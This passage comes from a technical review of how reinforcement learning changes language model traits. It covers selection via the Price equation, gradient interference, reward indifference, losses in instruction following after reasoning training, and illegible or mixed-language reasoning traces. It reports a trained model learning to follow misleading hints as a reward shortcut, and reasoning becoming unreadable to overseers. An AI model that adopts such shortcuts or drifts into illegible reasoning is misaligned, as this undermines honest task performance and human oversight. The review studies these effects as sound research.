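provided that the same response always gets the same trait score. In the example, $\omega$ is 1.436 for correct answers and 0.528 for wrong ones. The covariance is then −0.0163, which is exactly the drop from 90% to 88.4%. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which, as *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) explains, the average value of a trait rises when the trait covaries positively with fitness.

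Soubki and colleagues first trained a tabular policy with GRPO on 512 prompts, each with 16 possible responses. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each response, and they varied how strongly a second trait correlated with that quality. Although the reward was the same every time, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options and a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The reward again depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in testing. It did not learn to do this when 10% or 25% of the hints were right, or when there were no hints. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, so following it is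 no better than guessing. When at least half of the hints were right, following them was a good way to earn the reward, which makes this behaviour more a shortcut than a by-product.

Features of a model's internal activity changed in a similar way. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems and tracked 15 such features, which they had extracted with a sparse autoencoder. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, those with a negative correlation became less active, and those with almost none stayed near their starting levels. The changes levelled off after about three to five of the 20 updates, while accuracy kept improving. Correlations measured before training therefore predict the direction of a change reasonably well but its size poorly.

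The Price equation's estimates matched the features' step-by-step changes with a correlation of 0.98. This confirms that a sample of responses is enough to estimate the terms, but the equation is true by definition, so it would hold whatever caused the probabilities to change. Better evidence for selection comes from the experiments with the table policy and the hints, where the researchers changed the features' correlation with reward but kept the reward itself the same. They acknowledge that the equation explains changes between checkpoints but doesn't predict them.

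### Interference through shared weights

In a table, changing the responses to a maths prompt leaves every other prompt alone. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a step that improves its maths may also change how it writes emails. Let $L_A$ be the model's loss on maths and $L_B$ its loss on emails with a word limit, where lower is better. Their gradients, $g_A$ and $g_B$, point in the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A training step of size $\eta$ on maths moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_A$, and for a small step

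$$L_B(\theta-\eta g_A)-L_B(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B.$$

If the dot product is positive, the emails improve along with the maths, but if it is negative (the gradients are opposed), the emails get worse. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls the first case synergy and the second interference.

Suppose the model has only two weights, with $g_A=(4,1)$ and $g_B=(1,-2)$. The dot product is 4 − 2 = 2, so a step of size 0.01 on maths lowers the email loss by about 0.02. However, many optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into updates) rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size. If that turns the update direction into $(1,1)$, its dot product with $g_B$ is −1, so the same step size raises the email loss by about 0.01, even though the dot product of the original gradients is positive.

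For this reason, *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) measures the effect of the update as applied, including the rescaling and the momentum carried over from earlier steps. It also distinguishes two ways to fail at an old task with a fixed set of answers. The model can confuse one answer with another, or it can give more probability to responses outside the set. A single update can reduce the confusion while making the model less likely to give any answer in the set. A developer who compared the probabilities of those answers only with each other would see an improvement, while users would find that the model more often failed to answer in the required form.

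Opposed gradients are associated with forgetting in practice. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) examines this in Qwen and Llama models, using test questions whose gradients were opposed to the training. When these questions are split into thirds by strength of opposition, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 137 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in the most opposed third and only 4 in the least opposed third. The difference was smaller on medical questions, with 113 forgotten in the most opposed third and 37 in the least.

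*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports the same trend in a much simpler system, networks of adjustable resistors that learned one task and then another. When the two tasks were identical, the networks forgot nothing. As the second task moved towards the opposite of the first, the tasks' gradients became more opposed and the networks forgot more. The paper cautions that gradient overlap is only a local diagnostic. The dot product describes one small step from the current weights, and both gradients can be quite different a thousand steps later.

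Interference may also be weaker in larger models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compares how language models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters learned a rare task mixed into ordinary text. On a set of neurons important to the task, gradients from unrelated text had an average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1) of 0.10 with the task's gradient in the smallest model and almost zero in the largest. The smallest model's figure varied a lot, with a spread of 0.09. If the same holds for reinforcement learning, experiments on small models overstate the interference to expect in commercial ones.

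A trait that training has made more common on one task can also spread to others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If long solutions earn more reward in maths, the model may start to write longer emails as well. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality in this way.

Nobody can yet predict very well which traits will spread together. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment that used SFT to strengthen or weaken each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the others. Contestants tried to predict the results. The best entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects, where the highest possible score was 0.85. Its score fell to 0.28 if the effects it had left blank counted as predictions of no effect.

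### Indifference of the reward

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential update multiplies both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. A model that writes nine clean correct answers for every garbled correct one will keep doing so. But if something else shifts the ratio to five to one, the update will preserve the new ratio.

Chance alone can shift a behaviour that the reward does not mention, because each training step uses only a small sample of responses. Even if clean and garbled answers are equally accurate overall, the garbled answers in one sample may happen to be correct more often, and the update then makes garbled text more likely. These shifts cancel out on average across many runs, but they can add up within a single run, as in a random walk. If each step moves the rate of clean text by 0.1 percentage points in a random direction, the rate will typically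 be 1 point from where it started after 100 steps and 10 points away after 10,000 steps, which is about the length of R1-Zero's training.

Ordinary gradient training can make such a drift reinforce itself. Suppose the table stores an adjustable score for each response and turns these scores into probabilities, as a language model does with tokens. After an average gradient step of size $\eta$, the log of the ratio between two responses with equal reward $r$ changes by

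$$\Delta\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\eta\,(r-\bar r)\,(p_1-p_2),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all responses. A correct answer earns more than the average, so the more common of two correct responses gains on the rarer one. This protects clean text for as long as it is more common, but if garbled text ever overtakes it, training will widen the gap. It also means that the covariance with reward is only an approximate guide to what GRPO will do.

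Koller (2026) proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a model's wording can drift without limit under RLVR but not under SFT.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how much training runs can differ when the reward does not specify how the model should behave. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO, using the model's own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, as the reward and giving it no rating criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, though half worded the request for a rating differently. Some of the trained models claimed human-like feelings, one type sounded like a Party loyalist, and others produced "hyphenated word salad". Zhong calls this a toy project. A model could also come to rate one style above another, so the reward was not strictly neutral, and this feedback probably magnified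 differences that began by chance.

### Telling the causes apart

The three explanations predict different patterns of loss:

| | Selection | Interference | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign before training** | The trait covaries with reward within prompts | Gradients are opposed | Neither |
| **Repeated runs** | Change in the same direction | Lose similar abilities | Change in different directions |
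| **Where the loss appears** | On the training prompts first | On other tasks, even if the training responses look fine | In anything the reward leaves open |
| **When it levels off** | When the trait stops covarying with reward | When the gradients stop conflicting | Possibly never |

The Price equation can't separate these causes by itself, because $\omega$ includes the effects of all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, where knowing which pressure is responsible would let developers correct the cause instead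 of the symptom. They also hope measurements will settle disputes about how traits change, which have so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

Developers can check for selection before training. They sample responses from the starting model, score each one for correctness and for the trait, and compute the covariance between the two scores within each prompt. In the clean-text example, about 270 independent responses would be enough to put the covariance of −0.018 two standard errors from zero. If the training prompts contain no constraints, compliance can't covary with the reward, so developers should measure traits that affect compliance instead. For instance, selection for long solutions could later cause the model to break word limits.

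An experiment could test whether selection is the cause. GRPO normally compares each response with its whole group, but the experimenters could compare it only with others of the same style, clean or garbled. In the example, a correct clean answer would then get +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, while a correct garbled answer would get +0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. The average over all responses in each style would be zero, so training would still reward correctness but no longer favour garbled text. If clean text declined in ordinary runs but held steady in these, selection would be the likely cause.

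If it declined in both, the next step would be to compare several runs with different random seeds. Changes that vary in direction from run to run suggest indifference, whereas losses that recur suggest interference, especially if the abilities that decline are the ones whose gradients opposed the maths gradient before training. Blocking every update that harms those abilities would be less informative, because it might well prevent the loss whatever the cause.

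A small penalty for garbled text would also help to distinguish selection from indifference. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of any response with an unwanted trait. In the example, this changes the covariance of clean text with reward from −0.018 to −0.018 + 0.09$\lambda$, where 0.09 is the variance of the trait, so training favours clean text only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. Under indifference, the covariance starts at zero, and even a penalty of 0.01 favours clean text slightly, though the effect may take many steps to outweigh the noise.

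## Does training for reasoning weaken instruction following?

A reward for correct maths answers gives a model no reason to keep to a word limit, so training on it could weaken instruction following. The clearest losses so far followed SFT on long reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning alone probably caused a loss in one base model, but runs that started from instruct models have mostly left instruction following intact. Some apparent damage also comes from reasoning at length before answering, which can lead a model to break constraints even when its weights haven't changed.

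### The MathIF benchmark

The maths problems in MathIF range from school exercises to AIME, a hard US competition. Fu and colleagues gave each of the 420 problems one, two or three constraints from a set of 15, with 140 problems for each number of constraints. They tested 23 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

The best model, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of 50.71%, meaning it broke at least one constraint in about half of its responses. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-4B scored 44.05%, while a 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces scored 41.43%.

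Models met fewer constraints on harder problems. Qwen3-32B had a hard accuracy of 73.3% on the school exercises but 18.3% on AIME. Harder problems require longer reasoning, which may make models break more constraints. But the researchers also limited responses to 16,384 tokens, which may have caused some of the failures.

Constraints also made the answers less accurate. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without constraints and 64.3% with them. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, fell from 52.9% to 31.7%.

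These scores describe finished models, so they don't reveal what training changed. Fu and colleagues come closer to that by comparing three reasoning models with the instruct models from which their developers trained them:

| Instruct model | Reasoning model | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4% → 78.7% | 61.8% → 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0% → 58.0% | 60.1% → 51.5% |
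| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0% → 57.1% | 59.1% → 46.7% |

Falls of 12 to 23 points on IFEval's 541 prompts are far too large to be sampling error, so training for reasoning can seriously harm an assistant's instruction following. However, the developers made all three reasoning models by SFT, without reinforcement learning, so these results aren't evidence that reinforcement learning causes this harm.

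### The training runs on Qwen2.5

Fu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning directly by training four Qwen2.5 models on about 40,000 maths problems. For SFT, they used 18,000 correct traces from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. One variant added a reward of 0.1 for putting the reasoning inside special tags. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF.

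| Model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 7.86% | 7.86% | 9.52% | 10.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 7.86% | 7.62% | 10.48% | 14.52% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 7.86% | 7.14% | 8.33% | 7.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 8.09% | 8.57% | 7.85% | 7.86% |

Fifteen of the 16 trained models scored lower than their starting models, but most of the drops are small. The 7B model passed 67 prompts before training, 33 after SFT, 44 after reinforcement learning alone, and 61 with the format reward. If the totals before and after training came from separate samples, a difference as large as the one after SFT would occur by chance about 0.03% of the time, compared with about 2% for reinforcement learning alone and about 56% with the format reward.

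None of the 11 drops in the other three models is clearly more than sampling error. Even the largest, from 39 prompts to 30, would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Pooling the three models doesn't help much. Their combined passes fell from 122 to 108 out of 1,260 after reinforcement learning alone, and a difference that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might detect smaller losses, but it needs each prompt's result, not just the totals.

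The 7B model's loss from reinforcement learning is also less certain than its loss from SFT. The usual correction for 16 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.3%. The SFT result easily meets that threshold, but the result for reinforcement learning alone doesn't.

All four runs began from base models, so they can't show that a trained assistant became worse at following instructions. A base model may also pass some prompts by accident. A two-line solution stays under 500 words, and may well contain no commas, even if the request had no effect on it. If training then makes solutions longer, the accidental passes disappear and the score falls. Researchers could estimate how many passes were accidental by removing the constraints from the prompts and checking whether the responses still meet them.

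The format reward's effect also has several possible explanations. The reward may have helped the 7B model separate its working from its answer and so format the answer properly. If the checks ignore text inside the tags, the tags may simply have hidden commas and extra words from the checker. The model may also have changed less overall, since its average maths score rose to only 24.8%, compared with 28.4% without the format reward. The difference in hard accuracy between these two runs would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

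### The effect of long reasoning

Experiments that don't change a model's weights can separate the effect of long reasoning from any damage training did. Fu and colleagues' "Wait" experiment did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which met fewer constraints the longer they kept it reasoning. They used only the 90 school exercises, and they report soft accuracy but not how the longer reasoning affected the number of correct answers.

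Adding "Wait" once and then repeating the constraints at the end of the trace raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.81% to 59.29%, a gain of 65 prompts. The model could therefore have met the constraints in many of the responses where it originally broke them. But its correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 4.5 points in hard accuracy and lost 9.3 points in correctness. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained by reinforcement learning from a base model, gained less than a point in soft accuracy, while its correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

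The interruption may have caused some of these errors, since it sends a model back into reasoning it was about to finish. Adding "Wait" without the constraints would separate the effect of the interruption from that of the reminder.

In a third experiment, Fu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. Responses over the limit received no reward, which encouraged shorter reasoning.

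| Length limit in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14% | 36.62% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 39.88% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.75% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 35.87% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 34.13% | 39.82% |

Soft accuracy falls steadily as the limit rises, but hard accuracy gives only weak evidence of a decline. Its drop from 17.14% to 14.29% in the 8,000-token run is a loss of 12 prompts, which would occur by chance about 26% of the time. A trend test across the four limits gives a p-value of about 9%. The 4,000-token run improved the maths score by 3.9 points and lost only one MathIF prompt, so better maths did not require a noticeable loss of compliance. The shortest limit lowered the maths score by 7.4 points.

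Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning weakens instruction following by putting more text between the constraint and the answer. They find that responses with longer reasoning traces meet fewer constraints, but harder problems also produce longer traces, so difficulty could be the cause. *When Thinking Fails* found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of distance between a constraint and the response in conversations of four to ten user turns. Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final response. Distance alone doesn't seem to make a model break constraints, although a reasoning trace is different from a conversation.

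### Which constraints reasoning helps and hurts

*When Thinking Fails* covers 15 models and two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench's 1,150 instructions combine constraints that can depend on one another. Prompting models to reason step by step lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all of them. The size of the drop varied a lot. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

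The researchers read more than 1,500 cases and found that reasoning helped with tasks such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. Reasoning hurt when a model planned the content at length and then exceeded the word limit, or when it added seemingly useful content that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

They also looked for a cause in the models' attention. When a model writes a token, each layer gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. Let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the weight that layer $l$ gives to prompt token $j$ at step $t$, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units. If $C$ is the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints and $L$ is the number of layers, the constraint attention is

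$$\bar{\alpha}^{(t)}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

Attention to the constraints during the answer was usually lower when the model reasoned first than when it didn't. On average, the drop was larger in cases where reasoning made compliance worse.

Some of this fall in attention happens simply because the trace adds tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.005. After a trace of 1,800 more tokens, each would get 0.0005, even though the model would still treat the constraints like any other text. The model might also use a copy of the constraint that it wrote in the trace, which this measure leaves out. The larger drop in the failed cases is more informative, but it is only a correlation. An experiment that raised attention to the constraints without changing anything else would be better evidence that the drop causes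 the failures.

*When Thinking Fails* compares four remedies:

- put corrected examples in the prompt
- have the model review and revise its first response
- let the model decide whether a request needs reasoning
- train a separate classifier to make that decision.

The table shows IFEval scores for some of the models.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
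|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 49.0% | 40.7% | 13.1% | 34.9% | 45.7% | 47.5% |

The paper recommends the classifier as the most consistent remedy, although each model needs its own. But its baseline is each model's score with reasoning on. For 10 of the 13 models with listed IFEval scores, the classifier scored slightly lower than leaving reasoning off. A developer who only cared about these constraints could switch reasoning off. The classifier makes more sense when the model also has to solve problems that need reasoning.

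Review produced the largest gains on IFEval, but it made 10 of 14 models worse on ComplexBench. It involves more reasoning, so its success with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that how a model uses the extra text matters more than the amount.

Prompting a model to think step by step is an artificial way to produce reasoning, and many newer models have a built-in thinking mode. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared the IFEval scores of nine models with this mode on and off. Thinking lowered the scores of all five Qwen3 models, by 0.55 to 3.52 points. It raised the scores of three of Tencent's four Hunyuan models, by 1.48 to 3.33 points, and left the fourth unchanged. Even the largest drop, in Qwen3-1.7B, is not conclusive. With thinking on, the model passed 45 prompts that it had failed with thinking off, and failed 64 that it had passed. Chance would produce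 an imbalance this large about 7% of the time.

These averages are small because they combine larger changes in opposite directions. In the Qwen3 models, thinking improved compliance by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning, such as a required word count or number of placeholders. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points on constraints that a single slip can break, such as using no commas, writing only in lowercase or ending with an exact phrase.

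Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some difference between them was guaranteed. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all four showed the same pattern. Their scores rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points on the planning constraints and fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points on the others.

The length of the final answer explains much of the damage, since a longer answer offers more chances to break an instruction. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of Qwen3 answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%, the 8.5-point fall shrank to 2.3 points. The length of the reasoning trace was a poor predictor, and answers with longer traces had slightly better compliance on constraints that a single mistake can break.

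This may help explain why reasoning looks so different across benchmarks. Seven of MathIF's 15 constraints are the easily broken kind, and only two are the planning kind. The program-checked part of ComplexIF instead takes its constraints from IFBench, many of which require careful counting or placement, such as putting a keyword at an exact position.

Xu and colleagues found that reasoning helped a great deal there. It raised the share of tasks on which Qwen3.5-27B met every constraint from 22.3% to 37.6%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Qwen3.5 met more constraints even though its responses grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, so length doesn't have to weaken compliance.

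### Reinforcement learning on instruct models

Runs that start from an instruct model are the best test of whether reinforcement learning weakens an assistant's instruction following. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) used GRPO to train an instruct model on a narrow goal, the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests to a shop. The model's strict score on IFEval prompts fell from 82.62% to 82.19%, a difference of about two prompts, and its loose score rose from 85.40% to 86.70%.

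Other runs also suggest that large losses are unusual:

- *Co-rewarding* (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems, with rewards that don't require reference answers. It reports that the models kept their IFEval performance. Most of them were base models, but one was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.
- *Typhoon-S* (2026) trained models with GRPO on one of two narrow benchmarks and found no broad loss on a general suite in English and Thai. The suite included instruction following, but an overall result could conceal a loss on that part.
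- *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) started from an SFT model. Its MATH score rose by 36.07 points and its English IFEval score by 16.45 points, while its score on a Hindi version of IFEval fell by 2.12 points. The large gain in English suggests that the training may have rewarded more than maths, so this run says little about narrow rewards. The Hindi result is a reason to test instruction following in every language that matters to users.

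The main exception is the legal-data experiment by Thede and colleagues, in which GRPO with a learned reward noticeably weakened a Llama model's instruction following. Reinforcement learning can therefore weaken instruction following even when it starts from an instruct model.

The results on instruct models are reassuring about ordinary requests. But IFEval's constraints apply to general writing tasks, so these results don't rule out a decline in instruction following on maths prompts like those in MathIF.

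Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call the side effects of such training the "RLVR tax". This tax includes weaker instruction following, overconfidence, fewer admissions of ignorance, and greater safety and privacy risks. They argue that it is "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR", since SFT on reasoning and RLHF can have similar effects.

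Their own experiments measured how often models admit that they don't know an answer. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered. A model of the same size trained by SFT on reasoning traces left only 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. SFT was therefore enough to make a model attempt nearly every question, but accuracy on the questions that all the models attempted stayed at about 17%.

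Tu and colleagues rely on other researchers' results for instruction following. The claim that the decline is not unique to RLVR is well supported, because the largest losses in MathIF's comparisons came from SFT. There is also good evidence that the decline is not inevitable. Pyatkin and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 74.7% to 89.1% with a reward for meeting constraints, so reinforcement learning with automatic checks doesn't in itself make a model worse at following instructions. But that reward covered the ability being tested, so the result doesn't show that a reward for maths alone is harmless. Tu and colleagues recommend that developers either include instructions or format in the reward, or test instruction following separately.

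Models released in 2026 can combine strong reasoning with good compliance, at least on familiar constraints. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, has a thinking mode and scores near the ceiling on IFEval. On harder combinations of constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested, but it met every program-checked constraint on only 48.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 76.5%, on the part of the benchmark that covers requests about things like tone and audience. Developers train such models on many goals at once, so these scores show that training for reasoning doesn't have to weaken instruction following, but not what a narrow reward would do by itself.

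### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users sometimes want to control the reasoning as well as the answer, for example to read it in their own language or keep its cost down. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 300 maths, science and common-sense questions, each with one instruction about the reasoning. The instruction might require a particular language, a word limit, a closing disclaimer, JSON, capital letters only or no commas.

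Six open reasoning models followed an average of 15.6% of these instructions in their reasoning traces. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same instructions to reasoning written out in the main response, the average was 57.3%. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, followed about 25% in its traces and 78.7% in its responses. No model ever wrote its trace in JSON or entirely in capitals. Instructions about which language to use were much easier to follow, and DeepSeek-R1 followed them every time.

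Even the low scores partly reflect chance, because Kwon and colleagues set the word limits so that about a fifth of the traces from GPT-OSS-120B would have met them without any instruction.

The models also followed instructions less often on harder sets of questions, even after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. But each model's correlation is based on only five sets, so one or two unusual sets could easily account for it.

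ReasonIF has no scores from before the models learned to reason, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning destroyed their ability to follow instructions in their reasoning traces or they never had it. Kwon and colleagues suspect the training is at fault because it rewards correct answers on a large scale and puts little weight on the traces.

One of the two remedies tested was to tell a model that its trace had broken the instruction and let it try again. This raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points. Some of that gain came from second attempts that were shorter and so met the word limit more easily.

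The other remedy was SFT on traces edited to follow the instructions. Training on 238 examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 11% to 27%. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, which is within sampling error for 300 questions. Training on another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%, and chance would produce a nine-point fall from the original accuracy only about 1% of the time. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, because the training examples differed from the test questions.

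## Why does reasoning text become hard to read?

DeepSeek required R1-Zero to put its reasoning inside tags but set no other conditions on it, so that it could observe what developed during training. The model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to the base model, which had learned mainly from text in those two languages.

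Reinforcement learning could select for mixed-language or garbled reasoning because it helps a model reach the right answer, in which case making the text readable would lower accuracy. The text could also drift simply because the reward doesn't depend on readability, and then it might be made readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

### DeepSeek's repairs

For R1, DeepSeek began by training the base model on readable examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint of the same paper, describes how the company made them. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek had another of its models translate each trace into the language of the question to remove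 mixed languages.

The table shows some of the scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage of its training, beginning with SFT on these examples. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

| | R1-Zero | Readable examples | First RL | Second SFT | Second RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IFEval** | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| **AIME** | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| **CNMO** | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |

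The model in the second column is the base model after SFT on a few thousand examples, without any of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, so its 19-point lower score on AIME doesn't show how much readability affects performance. The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and 9.3 points worse on CNMO, but the two models' training differed in too many ways for these scores to isolate the effect of readable traces.

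DeepSeek tested a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in a trace that are in the target language, and added it to the 1 point given for a correct maths answer. Writing 5% of a trace in another language lowers the language reward by 0.05 points, but it still increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. The language reward therefore discourages mixing languages but doesn't rule it out. It also measures only the choice of language, so if the target is English, a trace of meaningless English words would get the full language reward.

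The test used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's data. The traces became steadily less consistent in language during reinforcement learning without the language reward, but stayed stable with it. Maths performance was about the same in both runs. Coding was slightly worse with the reward, but a single comparison on one model can't rule out chance.

Even with the language reward, some of DeepSeek's output was "chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before the second round of SFT. Language mixing also appeared in the second round of reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts were in several languages.

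### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 MATH problems in Chinese and counted how many solutions switched language at least once. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched on 8.8% of the problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), switched on 77.4%. Most switches were short. Only 4.3% of QwQ-32B-Preview's tokens were in a different language from the prompt, and many of these were English technical terms or stock phrases such as "Final Answer". When the problems were in English, it switched on only 0.6% of them.

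Comparing finished models gives only weak evidence about the cause. In the same test, R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although only R1 had trained with a language reward. Li and colleagues suspect that always choosing the most probable token produced this result, possibly by hiding some of R1-Zero's mixing.

They also examined checkpoints from a single RLVR run, which provide better evidence. Language mixing increased during training, and within each group, responses that mixed languages scored higher than those that didn't. GRPO would therefore have reinforced the mixing, as the selection explanation predicts.

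Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages itself improved accuracy by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English while it solved the Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the same restriction raised its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, so mixing can evidently help or hurt, depending on the problem. The restriction also blocked phrases that the model habitually used to check its work, such as "wait a minute", which may explain some of the 5.6-point loss.

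In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7B Qwen instruct model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model's average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, but Chinese words gradually became more common in its reasoning, even though all the training data were in English.

Responses that contained words from other languages generally earned lower rewards, and Xie and colleagues conclude that mixing languages hinders reasoning. But harder puzzles might both lower the reward and lead the model to use more Chinese. Li and colleagues found more switching in longer solutions, which tended to come from harder problems. If difficulty is responsible, Chinese words could look harmful across all the puzzles while helping on each one, as garbled text did in the earlier example with an easy and a hard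 problem. Comparing mixed and unmixed responses to the same puzzle would show whether mixing itself lowers the reward.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that some Chinese tokens might put the model into internal states that earn more reward, but they haven't tested this. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers some indirect support: it finds that the mix of languages in a reasoning trace mirrors the mix in the model's internal representations, although it doesn't link either to training.

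### Traces that look like nonsense

A bilingual reader can follow a trace that switches between English and Chinese, but some traces are harder to read. For example, a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since the phrase repeats a word, and thinks o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

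*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) measures how common illegible reasoning text is. In one experiment, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without seeing the answer options. GPT-4o graded the reasoning traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. The traces averaged 4.30, and about a fifth scored 7 or more.

A large part of that result came from the company that was running the model. The forum post *r1 cot illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of the experiment with the same code and questions but a different hosting provider:

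| | Original provider | New provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Average illegibility** | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| **Scores of 5 or more** | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| **Scores of 7 or more** | 20.3% | 0% |
| **Correct answers** | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| **Incorrect answers** | 40.3% | 28.8% |

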